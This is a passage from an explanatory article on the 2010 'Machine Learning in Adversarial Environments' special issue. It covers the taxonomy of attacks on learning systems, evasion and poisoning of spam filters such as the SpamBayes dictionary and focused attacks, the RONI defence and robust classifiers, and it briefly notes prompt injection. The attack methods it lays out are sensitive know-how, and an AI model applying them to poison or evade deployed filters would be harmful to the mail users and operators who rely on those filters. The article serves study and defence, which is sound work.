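# Laskov and Lippmann's 2010 Special Issue "Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments"

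## From a 2007 workshop to the 2010 editorial: how the editors framed the field

"Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments" is a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, published in November 2010. It covers learning systems that someone is trying to defeat, such as spam filters that spammers study and work around, network monitors that intruders try to evade, and search engines whose rankings website owners try to inflate. The guest editors were Pavel Laskov, of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST in Berlin and the University of Tübingen, and Richard Lippmann, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The issue contains a five-page editorial and four papers, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*Machine Learning, Volume 81, 2010*). The papers cover a taxonomy of attacks, classifiers that still work when some inputs are lost, malware that rewrites itself, and web spam (pages or links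 that exist to win an undeserved rank in search results).

Researchers now call this field adversarial machine learning. In their editorial, *Machine learning in adversarial environments*, Lippmann and Laskov (2010) called it "relatively new". They also suggested that its problems are manageable because attackers face limits on what they can change. The strength of that reason depends on which limits are meant, and the earlier literature already contained several.

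### How a classifier learns, and how an attacker interferes

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. It reduces each email to features, which are measured properties such as whether it contains the word "free".

The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the mid-2000s, needs little machinery. During training it counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. Each word then gets a weight:

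log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The weight is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. To judge a new email, the filter adds up the weights of its features, adds a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. Other classifiers set their weights differently, but most are trained to make few errors on the training examples in the hope that they will also make few errors later.

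That hope rests on the assumption that the training data and the later data come from the same probability distribution, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, begin from the same assumption and call it unrealistic in many real situations. It can fail without an attacker, as when people start writing about new topics. An attacker makes it fail on purpose, which is a harder problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that methods for ordinary drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier, whereas a spammer's changes depend almost entirely on it.

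An attacker (or adversary) can interfere with a classifier at two points. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier misjudges it, for instance by padding a spam message with words from ordinary correspondence. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which the classifier learns. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a 2006 article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, described an experiment in which a poisoned filter became more likely to call messages spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. The experimenters suggested ignoring common words, or moving their weights towards neutral, because an attacker can guess the common words a victim uses more easily than the rest of the victim's vocabulary.

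A classifier makes a false negative when it lets a harmful input through and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In spam filtering, false positives are usually much worse, since a stray advertisement wastes only a moment but a lost message may be important. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for each missed spam and at 10, 100 or 1,000 for each blocked legitimate message. Attackers may want either kind of error. A virus writer wants false negatives, while a dishonest merchant, in an example from Barreno and colleagues, might want false positives that block a competitor's customers.

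### The work before 2008

Of the 27 entries in the editorial's reference list, four are the issue's own papers and one is a workshop website. The other 22 come from learning theory, data mining, spam research and computer security. Security is the largest source, with nine entries from its conferences. Researchers in these fields had mostly worked separately on versions of the same problem.

The oldest entry is theoretical. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li asked how much malicious error a learner can stand. Their setting was "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error rate is at most some target ε. They gave the attacker complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. As Barreno and colleagues report the result, the attacker can in general prevent success once

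β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 10%, contamination of about 9% is enough, and for a target of 1%, slightly under 1% is enough. So in the worst case, a learner that has to be very accurate can tolerate very little poisoned data. The limit on the attacker is the share of the data they supply, and defenders can use the result to calculate what share should worry them. However, not every learning system fits the framework, and the result doesn't show what share a real attacker could reach.

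Dalvi and colleagues instead modeled evasion as a game. The adversary can alter only malicious inputs. Each alteration has a cost, and each spam message that gets through has a value. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message classified as innocent, and makes them only if they cost less than the spam is worth, because a spammer will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

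They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In one scenario, the adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam message. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. They then built a filter that anticipates the adversary. For each incoming email, it calculates which spam messages the adversary would have disguised as that email and counts their probability towards classifying it as spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages under the same attack. When the adversary could instead swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted one 164.

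The recovery is impressive, but it was achieved under favorable conditions. Each player knew the other's costs, and the adversary had complete knowledge of the original filter and assumed that it did not account for attacks. The adapted filter was also designed for a known kind of change, so its solution did not cover a spammer who mixed tactics.

Lowd and Meek studied how much an attacker can do with less knowledge in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (which also adds up word weights but sets them by a different criterion) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look worse, because spam of the time was already full of them. Common English words worked, but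 a spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam were more effective. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

All of that was guesswork from public sources, but an attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter labels it spam. The last two versions differ by a single word, but the filter passes one and blocks the other. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked version to find which words get it through. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they admitted may sound excessive and attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. The filters were even more vulnerable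 at 5%. Their preliminary results favoured frequent retraining as a remedy.

Security researchers had met the same problem in network traffic. Polygraph, a 2005 system, learned to recognise worms that change their appearance with every copy by finding features that the samples shared. The following year, James Newsome and colleagues showed how to mislead it. The attacker plants irrelevant features in every sample the defender is likely to collect, so the system treats these features as essential to the worm. The attacker then releases copies without them. Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee studied evasion attacks that encrypt malicious traffic so that it looks statistically like normal traffic to an intrusion detection system, which monitors a computer or network for signs of attack.

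Fewer people had designed classifiers from the start to withstand such attacks. The best-known attempt in the list is by Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis, who in 2006 modified the support vector machine, a standard classifier, so that it would not rely too heavily on features an attacker might delete. Dekel and colleagues return to that problem in the special issue.

### From the workshop to the special issue

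Lippmann had come to the subject from the security side. In 2006 he and Philip Chan edited *Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a special topic in another journal. Their introduction (Chan and Lippmann, 2006) describes an arms race in which spammers and filter designers kept adapting to each other. Spammers had begun to hide their text inside images. One paper in the collection used character recognition to read the images, which often halved the share of such spam that got through, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Commercial filtering companies seem to have adopted the approach. Spammers then distorted the text and varied the backgrounds so that people could read the images but software could not. Chan and Lippmann ended by asking whether any systematic approach could produce classifiers that hold up against such opponents.

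Laskov had been a project leader at Fraunhofer FIRST since 2001 and ran MIND, a German government-funded project on machine learning for intrusion detection, according to *Pavel Laskov, Ph.D*, a profile on the website of Adlershof, the Berlin science park where he worked. MIND's approach was to learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. A patient attacker might hope to retrain this kind of system.

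Laskov and Lippmann organised a workshop at NIPS 2007, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Call for Papers* (2007) scheduled that year's workshops for 7 and 8 December at the Whistler ski resort. The abstract, NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, lists among the workshop's aims to find problems and solutions common to different security applications and to get security and machine learning researchers talking to each other. A more basic aim was to find out whether machine learning can work well against adversaries at all.

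Six weeks later came the call for papers. Laskov (2008), in *CfP*, posted to the Machine Learning News group on 23 January, wrote that the behaviour of learning systems in adversarial environments was "currently not well understood". Earlier work, in this account, had found attacks on particular applications and algorithms that were robust in particular scenarios. What the field lacked was theory, and a sense of what the applications had in common. The call asked for papers on four groups of questions:

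- **Threats.** How can an adversary influence the various stages of learning, in general and in specific applications?
- **Theory.** How robust are current algorithms against common attacks, how much effort does an attack take, and what does robustness cost in accuracy?
- **Specialised algorithms.** How can learning methods deal with attacks on feature extraction, training and classification, how well do they work in practice, and at what price?
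- **Applications.** How can learning help in fields such as computer security, spam filtering and fraud detection, and where else might the subject matter?

The editors planned to receive papers by 31 March 2008 and make final decisions by 22 August, but the dates printed on the papers show that the schedule slipped badly. Two of the four papers arrived on the day of the deadline, one by Dekel and colleagues and the other a study of self-rewriting malware by Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009), *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*. *Graph regularization methods for Web spam detection*, by Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo (2010), arrived more than three months late.

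| Paper | Received | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dekel and colleagues | 31 March 2008 | 11 June 2009 |
| Song and colleagues | 31 March 2008 | 7 August 2009 |
| Abernethy and colleagues | 9 July 2008 | 17 February 2010 |
| Barreno and colleagues | 8 April 2008 | 15 April 2010 |

The first acceptance came almost ten months after the planned date for final decisions, and the issue appeared more than two years after that date. The papers are therefore best read as work begun by 2008 and revised over the next two years.

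### The editorial's argument

Lippmann and Laskov open the abstract of their editorial by predicting that adversaries will try to get around machine learning wherever it is used to prevent illegal or unsanctioned activity and there is money to be made. The call had made nearly the same prediction without mentioning money, and the workshop abstract had listed ideological and national conflicts alongside profit. The economic version is narrower but more useful, because an attacker seeking profit has a budget. Dalvi and colleagues had relied on this when they modeled a spammer who gives up on messages that cost too much to disguise. A government that wants to get into a particular network may not give up so soon.

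The editors then wrote that constraints on how adversaries can manipulate training and test data make the problems "tractable and interesting". The call had included the question of how much effort an attack requires, but it had not described the attacker's limits as making the subject workable.

Extreme cases show why some such limit is necessary. Barreno and colleagues observe that if an attacker writes all of the training data, it is hard to see how the classifier could learn anything useful. Similarly, no filter could stop a spammer who could turn any advertisement into an exact copy of a legitimate letter and still make the sale. Real attackers do face such limits. Malicious code still has to run after its author disguises it, and a spammer usually cannot choose the labels if the defender labels the training mail by hand.

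The attacker's necessary limits are not always known, though. Someone has to write them down in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and the defence is only as good as that statement. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the ability to send test messages cut the number of words needed for an attack on the same filter from well over a hundred to 30. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues overestimate the attacker, as is usual in computer security. This is prudent, but it loses some of the tractability that the editors were counting on.

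The editors also wanted researchers from several disciplines to cooperate. They drew the issue's examples from email spam, computer intrusion and web search, then named three problems for the field to work on.

The first was "predicting the future of the arms races created by adversarial learning". Dalvi and colleagues had already found game theory awkward to use for this. Computing an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side has reason to abandon, is in general infeasible because the best known general methods would take time triply exponential in the number of features. When Dalvi's group simulated repeated rounds of the word-adding game, the players never settled on fixed strategies. Words that had helped spam get through in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them and they became useful again. As a result, the filter's performance alternated between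 two levels.

The second problem was "developing effective long-term defensive strategies". Most of the remedies available at the time were short-term. Lippmann lectured on the same theme at Dartmouth College in January 2011. According to the student newspaper's report, The Dartmouth's *MIT speaker warns against hackers* (2011), he advised keeping the training data and the details of the classifier away from attackers, combining several classifiers with randomised settings to make them harder to reverse engineer, and retraining often because defences go out of date. "Adversarial learning engenders an arms race," he told the audience, and his advice was about keeping up with attackers.

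The third was to create algorithms able to handle "the massive amounts of training and test data available for internet-scale problems". Experiments at the time fell far short of this. Dalvi and colleagues used two collections of fewer than 3,000 emails each. Lowd and Meek used half a million messages, with just under 290,000 features, which was much closer to what a mail provider handles, but their standard filters had no built-in defence.

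## A taxonomy of attacks and the poisoned spam filter

Most earlier researchers had each studied one kind of attacker, in terms that made their results hard to compare. Barreno and three other computer scientists at Berkeley proposed a taxonomy meant to cover all these attackers. They published a first version in 2006, and the 2010 paper adds a formal game, a survey of known attacks and a case study in which they poison a working spam filter.

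### Three axes and eight classes

The taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes. The first is influence, or what the attacker can reach. A causative attack changes the training data, whereas an exploratory attack exploits mistakes the classifier already makes. The second is security violation, or the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack aims for false negatives, and an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually through false positives. The third is specificity, or how many inputs matter to the attacker. A targeted attack focuses on one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack on a broad class. The axes are independent and have two categories each, which gives eight classes of attack, although Barreno and colleagues describe each axis, and specificity above all, as a spectrum.

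Influence and security violation together make four main cells, and the paper has a spam example for each.

In a causative integrity attack, the spammer trains the filter to accept a message before sending it. To prepare for an advertisement that reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer might first send a harmless message such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same words, so a filter that ignores word order can't distinguish them. Once it has learned to classify the harmless message as legitimate, it is likely to let the advertisement through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it is harder with words like "Viagra" that are already strong signs of spam.

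A causative availability attack makes the filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and a filter trained on these messages treats those words as signs of spam.

Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack, as when Lowd and Meek padded spam with innocent words.

In an exploratory availability attack, the spammer sends a huge campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. The resulting bounces, holiday auto-replies and angry answers bury the victim's real mail.

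The forged-sender example is an awkward fit, since the filter could judge every reply correctly and the inbox would still be useless. Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who can't influence a system's training has easier ways to shut it down. They do suggest one such attack. Some filters analysed images, which took much longer than analysing text, so a flood of messages with pictures could delay everyone's mail.

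Specificity then divides each cell into targeted and indiscriminate attacks. The watch seller's attack is targeted if one particular advertisement has to get through, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. An indiscriminate attack succeeds if the filter misclassifies just one of the variants.

### The game between attacker and defender

The axes also set the rules of a game. For an exploratory attack it runs as follows:

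1. The defender picks a learning procedure, H.
2. The attacker picks a procedure, A, for shaping the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. Training data X arrive from a source the attacker does not control, and the defender's procedure turns them into a classifier, f = H(X).
4. The attacker's procedure uses whatever it can find out about X and f to produce the test inputs.
5. Each test input x, with true label y, adds a cost C(x, f(x), y) to the defender's total.

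In a causative attack, the attacker also picks a procedure for shaping the training data and so influences f. The other two axes determine which errors carry the most loss. In an integrity attack these are false negatives, and in a targeted attack they are errors on a few inputs. For simplicity, the paper usually treats the defender's loss as the attacker's gain.

Here the defender commits to a procedure first, and the attacker may then study the resulting classifier, either from prior knowledge or by sending it test inputs. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the filter moved last, adapting to a spammer who was still optimising against the old filter. Barreno and colleagues point out another drawback: if the spammer changes nothing, the adapted filter misclassifies some messages that the original would have classified correctly.

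They do not solve their game for either side, though. It describes what each player controls and knows, but leaves open hard quantitative questions, such as how much of the training data an attacker needs.

### The Kearns and Li bound

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that an attacker who supplies a share ε / (1 + ε) of the training data can keep a learner from reaching an error rate of ε. Barreno and colleagues take their theoretical answer from this bound.

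A spam example with a target error of 10% shows how the proof works. Two possible rules for telling spam from legitimate mail agree on everything except two kinds of message, A and B. One rule classifies A as spam and B as legitimate, and the other does the reverse. Whichever rule is true, the disputed messages make up 10% of real spam and 10% of real legitimate mail.

Suppose A is really spam. Out of every 110 training examples labelled as spam, 100 are genuine, including 10 of kind A. The attacker supplies the other 10, all of kind B. If B were really the spam, the attacker would plant 10 examples of kind A alongside 10 genuine ones of kind B. The mixture is the same in both cases, and the attacker can do the same to the examples labelled legitimate. The training data therefore can't show which kind is spam, and choosing wrongly gives an error rate of at least 10%. The attacker has supplied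 10 examples in 110, or 9.1%. In general, the planted share β has to match the share of genuine examples of the disputed kind, (1 − β)ε, and solving for β gives the bound.

Neither more data nor more computing power helps, since a larger sample contains the same mixture. Researchers still rely on this result. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites it to show that the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on any algorithm's error.

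The bound gives a level of contamination at which every learner can fail. A particular learner may fail at a much lower level, so the bound is not a safety margin. It also assumes an attacker who can choose both the examples and their labels. The spam filter in the case study broke down at 1% contamination, even though the attacker could not choose labels.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. That year, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues' *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* described the attacks that the special issue's paper reviews and extends.

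They restricted the attacker in two ways. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and the filter always learned the attack emails as spam. Both restrictions seem realistic. If an organisation retrains on all its mail, the training set includes the attack emails automatically. If someone labels the training mail by hand, they will correctly label the attack emails as spam. Hand labelling therefore offers no protection here, although it blocks some other attacks.

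SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Before some smoothing for words it has rarely seen, the score is

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a message. With the default settings it delivers the message if the result is at most 0.15, marks it as spam above 0.9, and otherwise labels it "unsure".

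An invented example shows why a few emails can do so much damage. In an inbox with 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages, a word that appears in two legitimate messages and no spam has a spam score of 0. Ten attack emails containing that word raise its score to 0.83. If they also contain a common word, found in 50 legitimate messages and five spam ones, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. Rare words are more vulnerable, and an attacker who sends a whole dictionary can affect thousands of them at once.

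Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack. It is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. The spammer hopes the victim will lose so much real mail that they switch the filter off and see the advertisements again. The experiments used three word lists: the Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words; the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts; and, for an idealised attack that no spammer could carry out in practice, every possible word.

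For the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues drew sample inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, from the TREC 2005 corpus, a research collection of 92,189 emails built around Enron's mail. They then contaminated the training set with about ten attack emails, or 1% of the total. The figures below show the effect on legitimate mail.

| Attack | Delivered | Unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
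| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more harm than the larger dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. In the 2008 experiments, with inboxes of 10,000 messages, the same list at 1% contamination caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, which is a milder result but still enough to make most people give up on it.

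The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged, because each attack email is very long. In the larger inboxes, at 2% contamination, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. Capping the length of training emails would presumably have forced the attacker to send many more emails, though the experimenters did not test this.

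In the focused attack, the attacker tries to stop one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam filled with words that email is likely to contain, like the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. To simulate partial knowledge, the experimenters let the attacker guess each word of the target email with a fixed probability. At 1% contamination, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words cut the email's chance of delivery to 30%, and one who guessed half the words cut it to 5.8%.

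### The Reject On Negative Impact defence

Barreno and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which checks whether each new training email would harm the filter before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one classifier on a small set of trusted mail and another on the same set plus the new email. Both then classify a "quiz" set of messages with known labels. If the classifier trained with the new email does substantially worse, the defender throws that email out.

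"Substantially" needs a definition, because ordinary emails also shift the results a little. In the experiments, each training set and each quiz set had 100 messages, and the researchers averaged results over three such pairs. They measured the effects of 50 ordinary emails in the same way and rejected any candidate whose effect fell more than three standard deviations below the median. Every dictionary email fell more than five standard deviations below it. The defence rejected them all, whichever word list they used, and delivery of legitimate mail returned to 95%.

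It did much less against the focused attack. The table gives the share of target emails that still reached the inbox.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Delivered without defence | Delivered with defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI caught only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. RONI's quiz set contains mail that has already arrived. A dictionary email damages so much vocabulary that some of the damage is bound to show up there, but a focused email damages the words of one message that has not arrived yet. Unless that message resembles the quiz mail, the test misses the damage. The detection rate rises with better guesses because a longer list of words overlaps more with other people's messages, but an attacker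 who knows every word still succeeds about four times in five.

The defence has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. It excluded about 3% of ordinary mail from training, and the share of legitimate mail delivered correctly fell from 97% to 95%. Oddly, the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long, in code the researchers had not tried to speed up. They also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which would slow the learning that makes such filters useful.

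The tests used the original dictionary emails, which were not designed to evade RONI. Because the defence judges emails one at a time, an obvious response would be to split the dictionary over many shorter messages, each with a small effect. Nelson and colleagues had noted that attackers could adapt to detection based on email size or word distribution, and chose not to pursue that arms race.

This complicates the editors' point about limits on attackers. The experiment's limits on headers, labels and the share of messages did not protect the filter. RONI succeeded because an attacker who wants to ruin all of someone's mail has to do damage that the defender can measure, a constraint that does not apply to a targeted attacker.

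Nelson and colleagues had also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the data, reasoning that an attack that raises every score leaves the ranking of messages intact. This protected legitimate mail much better, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even at 1% contamination.

### What Barreno and colleagues left open

The paper points to two existing bodies of theory for stronger defences against poisoning. One is robust statistics, which studies procedures whose results a small amount of bad data cannot change much. One of its measures, the breakdown point, is the share of bad data at which an attacker can push the result anywhere. An average has a very low breakdown point because a single extreme value is enough, while a median breaks down only when about half the data are bad.

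The other is online learning with experts. The defender runs several classifiers and weights their predictions according to how well each has done so far. For some versions of this set-up, the combination does nearly as well over time as the best single classifier, even if the attacker controls all of the data. But this guarantee is only relative to the best classifier, so if every classifier in the set fails, the combination fails too.

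The authors named three open questions of their own. The first is how to measure the information a learning system leaks. A spam filter's treatment of certain words may reveal who writes to its users and about what, or help someone plan an attack. Counting leaked bits is not enough, since exposing a nine-digit social security number does far more damage than exposing a nine-digit postal code. They wondered whether a "theory of information for security" could put a value on what leaks.

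Barreno and colleagues also wanted to measure the effort an attack takes. Lowd and Meek had begun to do this for evasion, in work separate from their good-word experiments. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. They showed that an attacker can find the smallest change that evades such a classifier with a manageable number of test queries, under some restrictions on how the attacker measures the change. Barreno and colleagues expected poisoning to be harder to analyse.

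The last question is whether more complex models are safer. Some evidence suggested that they are. If an attacker generates text that matches normal traffic word by word, a detector that looks at pairs of words will still detect the difference. If the attacker matches the pairs too, the detector has to look at triples. But complex models need more data and are more likely to overfit, which means they learn accidents of the training set. The authors did not know whether the added safety outweighs these drawbacks.

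### The axes in NIST's 2025 taxonomy

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy still keeps much of the 2010 scheme. It divides attacks into those at training time and those after deployment, which is the old influence axis with "poisoning" and "evasion" as the everyday terms. It also keeps integrity and availability as attacker goals and, within poisoning, the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

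The meanings of "availability" and "integrity" have shifted since 2010, however. Back then, an availability attack mostly meant causing false positives. In the NIST taxonomy, an availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system, and an integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack and targeted poisoning as an integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues classed the focused attack on a rival's bid as an availability attack, but it would now count as an integrity attack. At least for poisoning, the axes are no longer independent, so they no longer produce the original eight classes.

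The newer taxonomy also has more categories. It treats privacy violations as a separate attacker goal, which covers attempts to extract training data or the model itself and develops the 2010 question about leaked information. Attacks that drive up a model's energy use or response time are called "energy-latency attacks", and they resemble the flood of picture emails that Barreno and colleagues imagined. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and by what they control, including whether they can set training labels. For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker tries to get around the developer's restrictions on a model, and prompt injection, where the attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads.

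Their assessment of defences fits the SpamBayes results. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy. They list RONI among the early methods for cleaning training data, although they wrongly expand the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest". They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". To reduce the risk, they suggest restricting access to the training data, checking and cleaning it, and keeping verifiable records of where it came from.

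## Missing features, web spam and disguised malware: the other three papers

The issue's other three papers deal mainly with evasion (exploratory attacks in the taxonomy). Their attackers are a spammer who spoils some of a filter's features, a website owner who builds sham sites, and an intruder whose code looks different in every copy. All three attackers face limits, some of which help the defender much more than others.

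### Classifiers that survive missing features

Dekel and colleagues studied classifiers that lose some of their features after training. A spammer might tamper with a filter's features, but features can also be lost without an opponent. A diagnostic program may be trained on patients who had every medical test and then used on patients whose insurance covers only some of them. The researchers prepared for the worst case, reasoning that a classifier that can withstand malicious damage can also handle accidental damage.

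In their model, each feature j has a value v_j that reflects its importance. The attacker may delete, by setting to zero, any set of features whose v_j add up to no more than a limit N. The attacker knows exactly how the classifier works and can choose a different set for every input.

The classifier adds up weighted features, as naive Bayes does, plus a constant b, and the sign of the total decides the class. Dekel and colleagues set the weights with a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear:

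minimise the average of ξ_i over the training examples, subject to

y_i (b + Σ_{j in J} w_j x_ij) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ_i, for every example i and every set J of features the attacker could leave intact,

ξ_i ≥ 0, and −C ≤ w_j ≤ C.

Here y_i is the true label, +1 or −1, so the left side is positive when the classifier is right. V(J) is the total value of the surviving features, and P is the value of all the features minus N. If the attacker uses the whole budget, V(J)/P equals 1, and the classifier must be right by a margin of at least 1 or incur a penalty ξ_i. If the attacker deletes less, the required margin is larger, because the classifier has more evidence. Any example that the classifier could get wrong after a permitted deletion has a penalty of at least 1, so the average penalty is at least the share of training examples on which the attacker could succeed.

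The difficulty is the number of possible deletions. An attacker who can delete any ten of 57 equally valued features has about 43 billion ways to do it, and each requires its own constraint for every training example. But only the most damaging deletion matters for a given example, and finding it is also an optimisation problem. If the attacker may delete fractions of features, that problem is a linear program too, and every linear program has a "dual" with the same optimal value. Dekel and colleagues substituted the dual, which reduced the number of constraints to roughly the number of examples times the number of features. The shorter program is exact when every feature's value is 0 or 1. Otherwise it overestimates the damage an attacker can do by a bounded amount.

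Even so, the running time grows with the square of the number of features, and the largest experiment needed a server with 16 GB of memory. The second algorithm is a version of the Perceptron, a classic method that learns from one example at a time:

1. Take the next example and hide whichever permitted set of features hurts the classifier most.
2. If the classifier is still right by the required margin, leave the weights alone.
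3. Otherwise, shift the weights of the visible features towards the right answer, and cut back any weight that passes C or −C.
4. At the end, average the weights over all the rounds.

This version is simpler and needs little memory. In the experiments, it did better than the linear program when the attacker corrupted features but seemed slightly worse when the attacker deleted them.

Both algorithms cap the largest weight at C. Many standard methods limit the sum of the squared weights instead, which allows one large weight if the others are small. Suppose there are ten equally good features, each equal to +1 in spam and −1 in legitimate mail. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest gives spam a score of 1, but if the attacker deletes that feature, the score drops to 0, which favors neither class. With a cap of 0.1, the classifier can only reach a score of 1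 by putting a weight of 0.1 on every feature. One deletion then lowers the score to 0.9, and even after nine deletions it is 0.1, so the message is still classified as spam.

A standard support vector machine would also spread its weight across ten identical features. But when some features are better than others, it relies most on the best ones, which makes it vulnerable to a knowledgeable attacker who deletes those first.

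Dekel and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features and flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so the ordinary features could not predict the labels perfectly. They then added two features that copied the label. With one copy missing, both the support vector machine and the linear program made no errors. With both missing, the support vector machine's error rate was 0.477, close to chance, while the linear program's was 0.22, close to the best possible. But the researchers had set the linear program's budget to exactly the combined value of the two copies, so the defender in effect knew the size of the attack in advance.

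They also used four public datasets and compared their algorithms with a standard support vector machine and with a 2008 refinement of Globerson and Roweis's robust method, the strongest alternative they knew of.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Against the standard machine | Against the earlier robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 569 | 10 | Better for deletion, equal for corruption | No clear difference |
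| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | Better | No clear difference |
| USPS handwritten digits | 9,298 | 256 | Better | Better |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 70,000 | 784 | Better | Better |

The new algorithms beat the earlier robust method only on data with plenty of redundancy, such as the hundreds of pixels in an image. They did no better than the earlier method on spam, the only security problem of the four.

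The digit results also depend on the value assigned to each feature, because the attacker can only delete features up to a limit on their total value. The researchers set a feature's value by how much it reveals about the label on its own, so deleting the most useful pixels uses up the most of that limit. When they gave all the MNIST pixels the same value, a low limit was enough to devastate every classifier they tested, including their own. They argued that an engineer could protect important pixels with more reliable sensors. That makes sense for a camera, but it's less clear what would protect an informative word in an email. A spammer may be unable to drop the product's name but could easily reword the rest.

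The attacker in this model also chooses which features to delete or corrupt, but not what replaces them. A deleted feature becomes zero and a corrupted one becomes random noise. Random errors partly cancel out, so the total noise grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features, while the evidence from the intact features grows in proportion to their number. The guarantees do not cover attacks like those in Lowd and Meek's experiments, where the spammers picked the words they added, because the resulting errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

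Dekel and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker doesn't improve with time. They still expected some benefit against a spammer who ruins features one by one. The defender eventually has to design new features and retrain, but a classifier that relies on many features should last longer, which would "slow down the arms-race cycle". This argument is reasonable, though they ran no experiment to measure how much longer the classifier would last.

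### Web spam and the direction of links

Abernethy and colleagues' system, WITCH (Webspam Identification Through Content and Hyperlinks), judges whole hosts, meaning all the pages that share a host name. Spammers write their own pages, so they can fake much of what a classifier measures about the content. They can also link to respectable sites to look respectable themselves. But they usually cannot make honest sites link back, and WITCH relies on this limit. The researchers could observe it in the labelled part of their data, where only 1.8% of the links leaving honest hosts led to spam hosts, while 14.7% of the links leaving spam hosts led to honest ones.

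WITCH gives each host i a score, s_i = w · x_i + z_i. The first part is a weighted sum of the host's features, and z_i is an adjustment for that host alone. A positive score means spam. Training finds the weights and adjustments that minimise

(1/l) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i s_i)² + λ₁ Σ w_k² + λ₂ Σ z_i² + γ Σ a_ij Φ(s_i, s_j).

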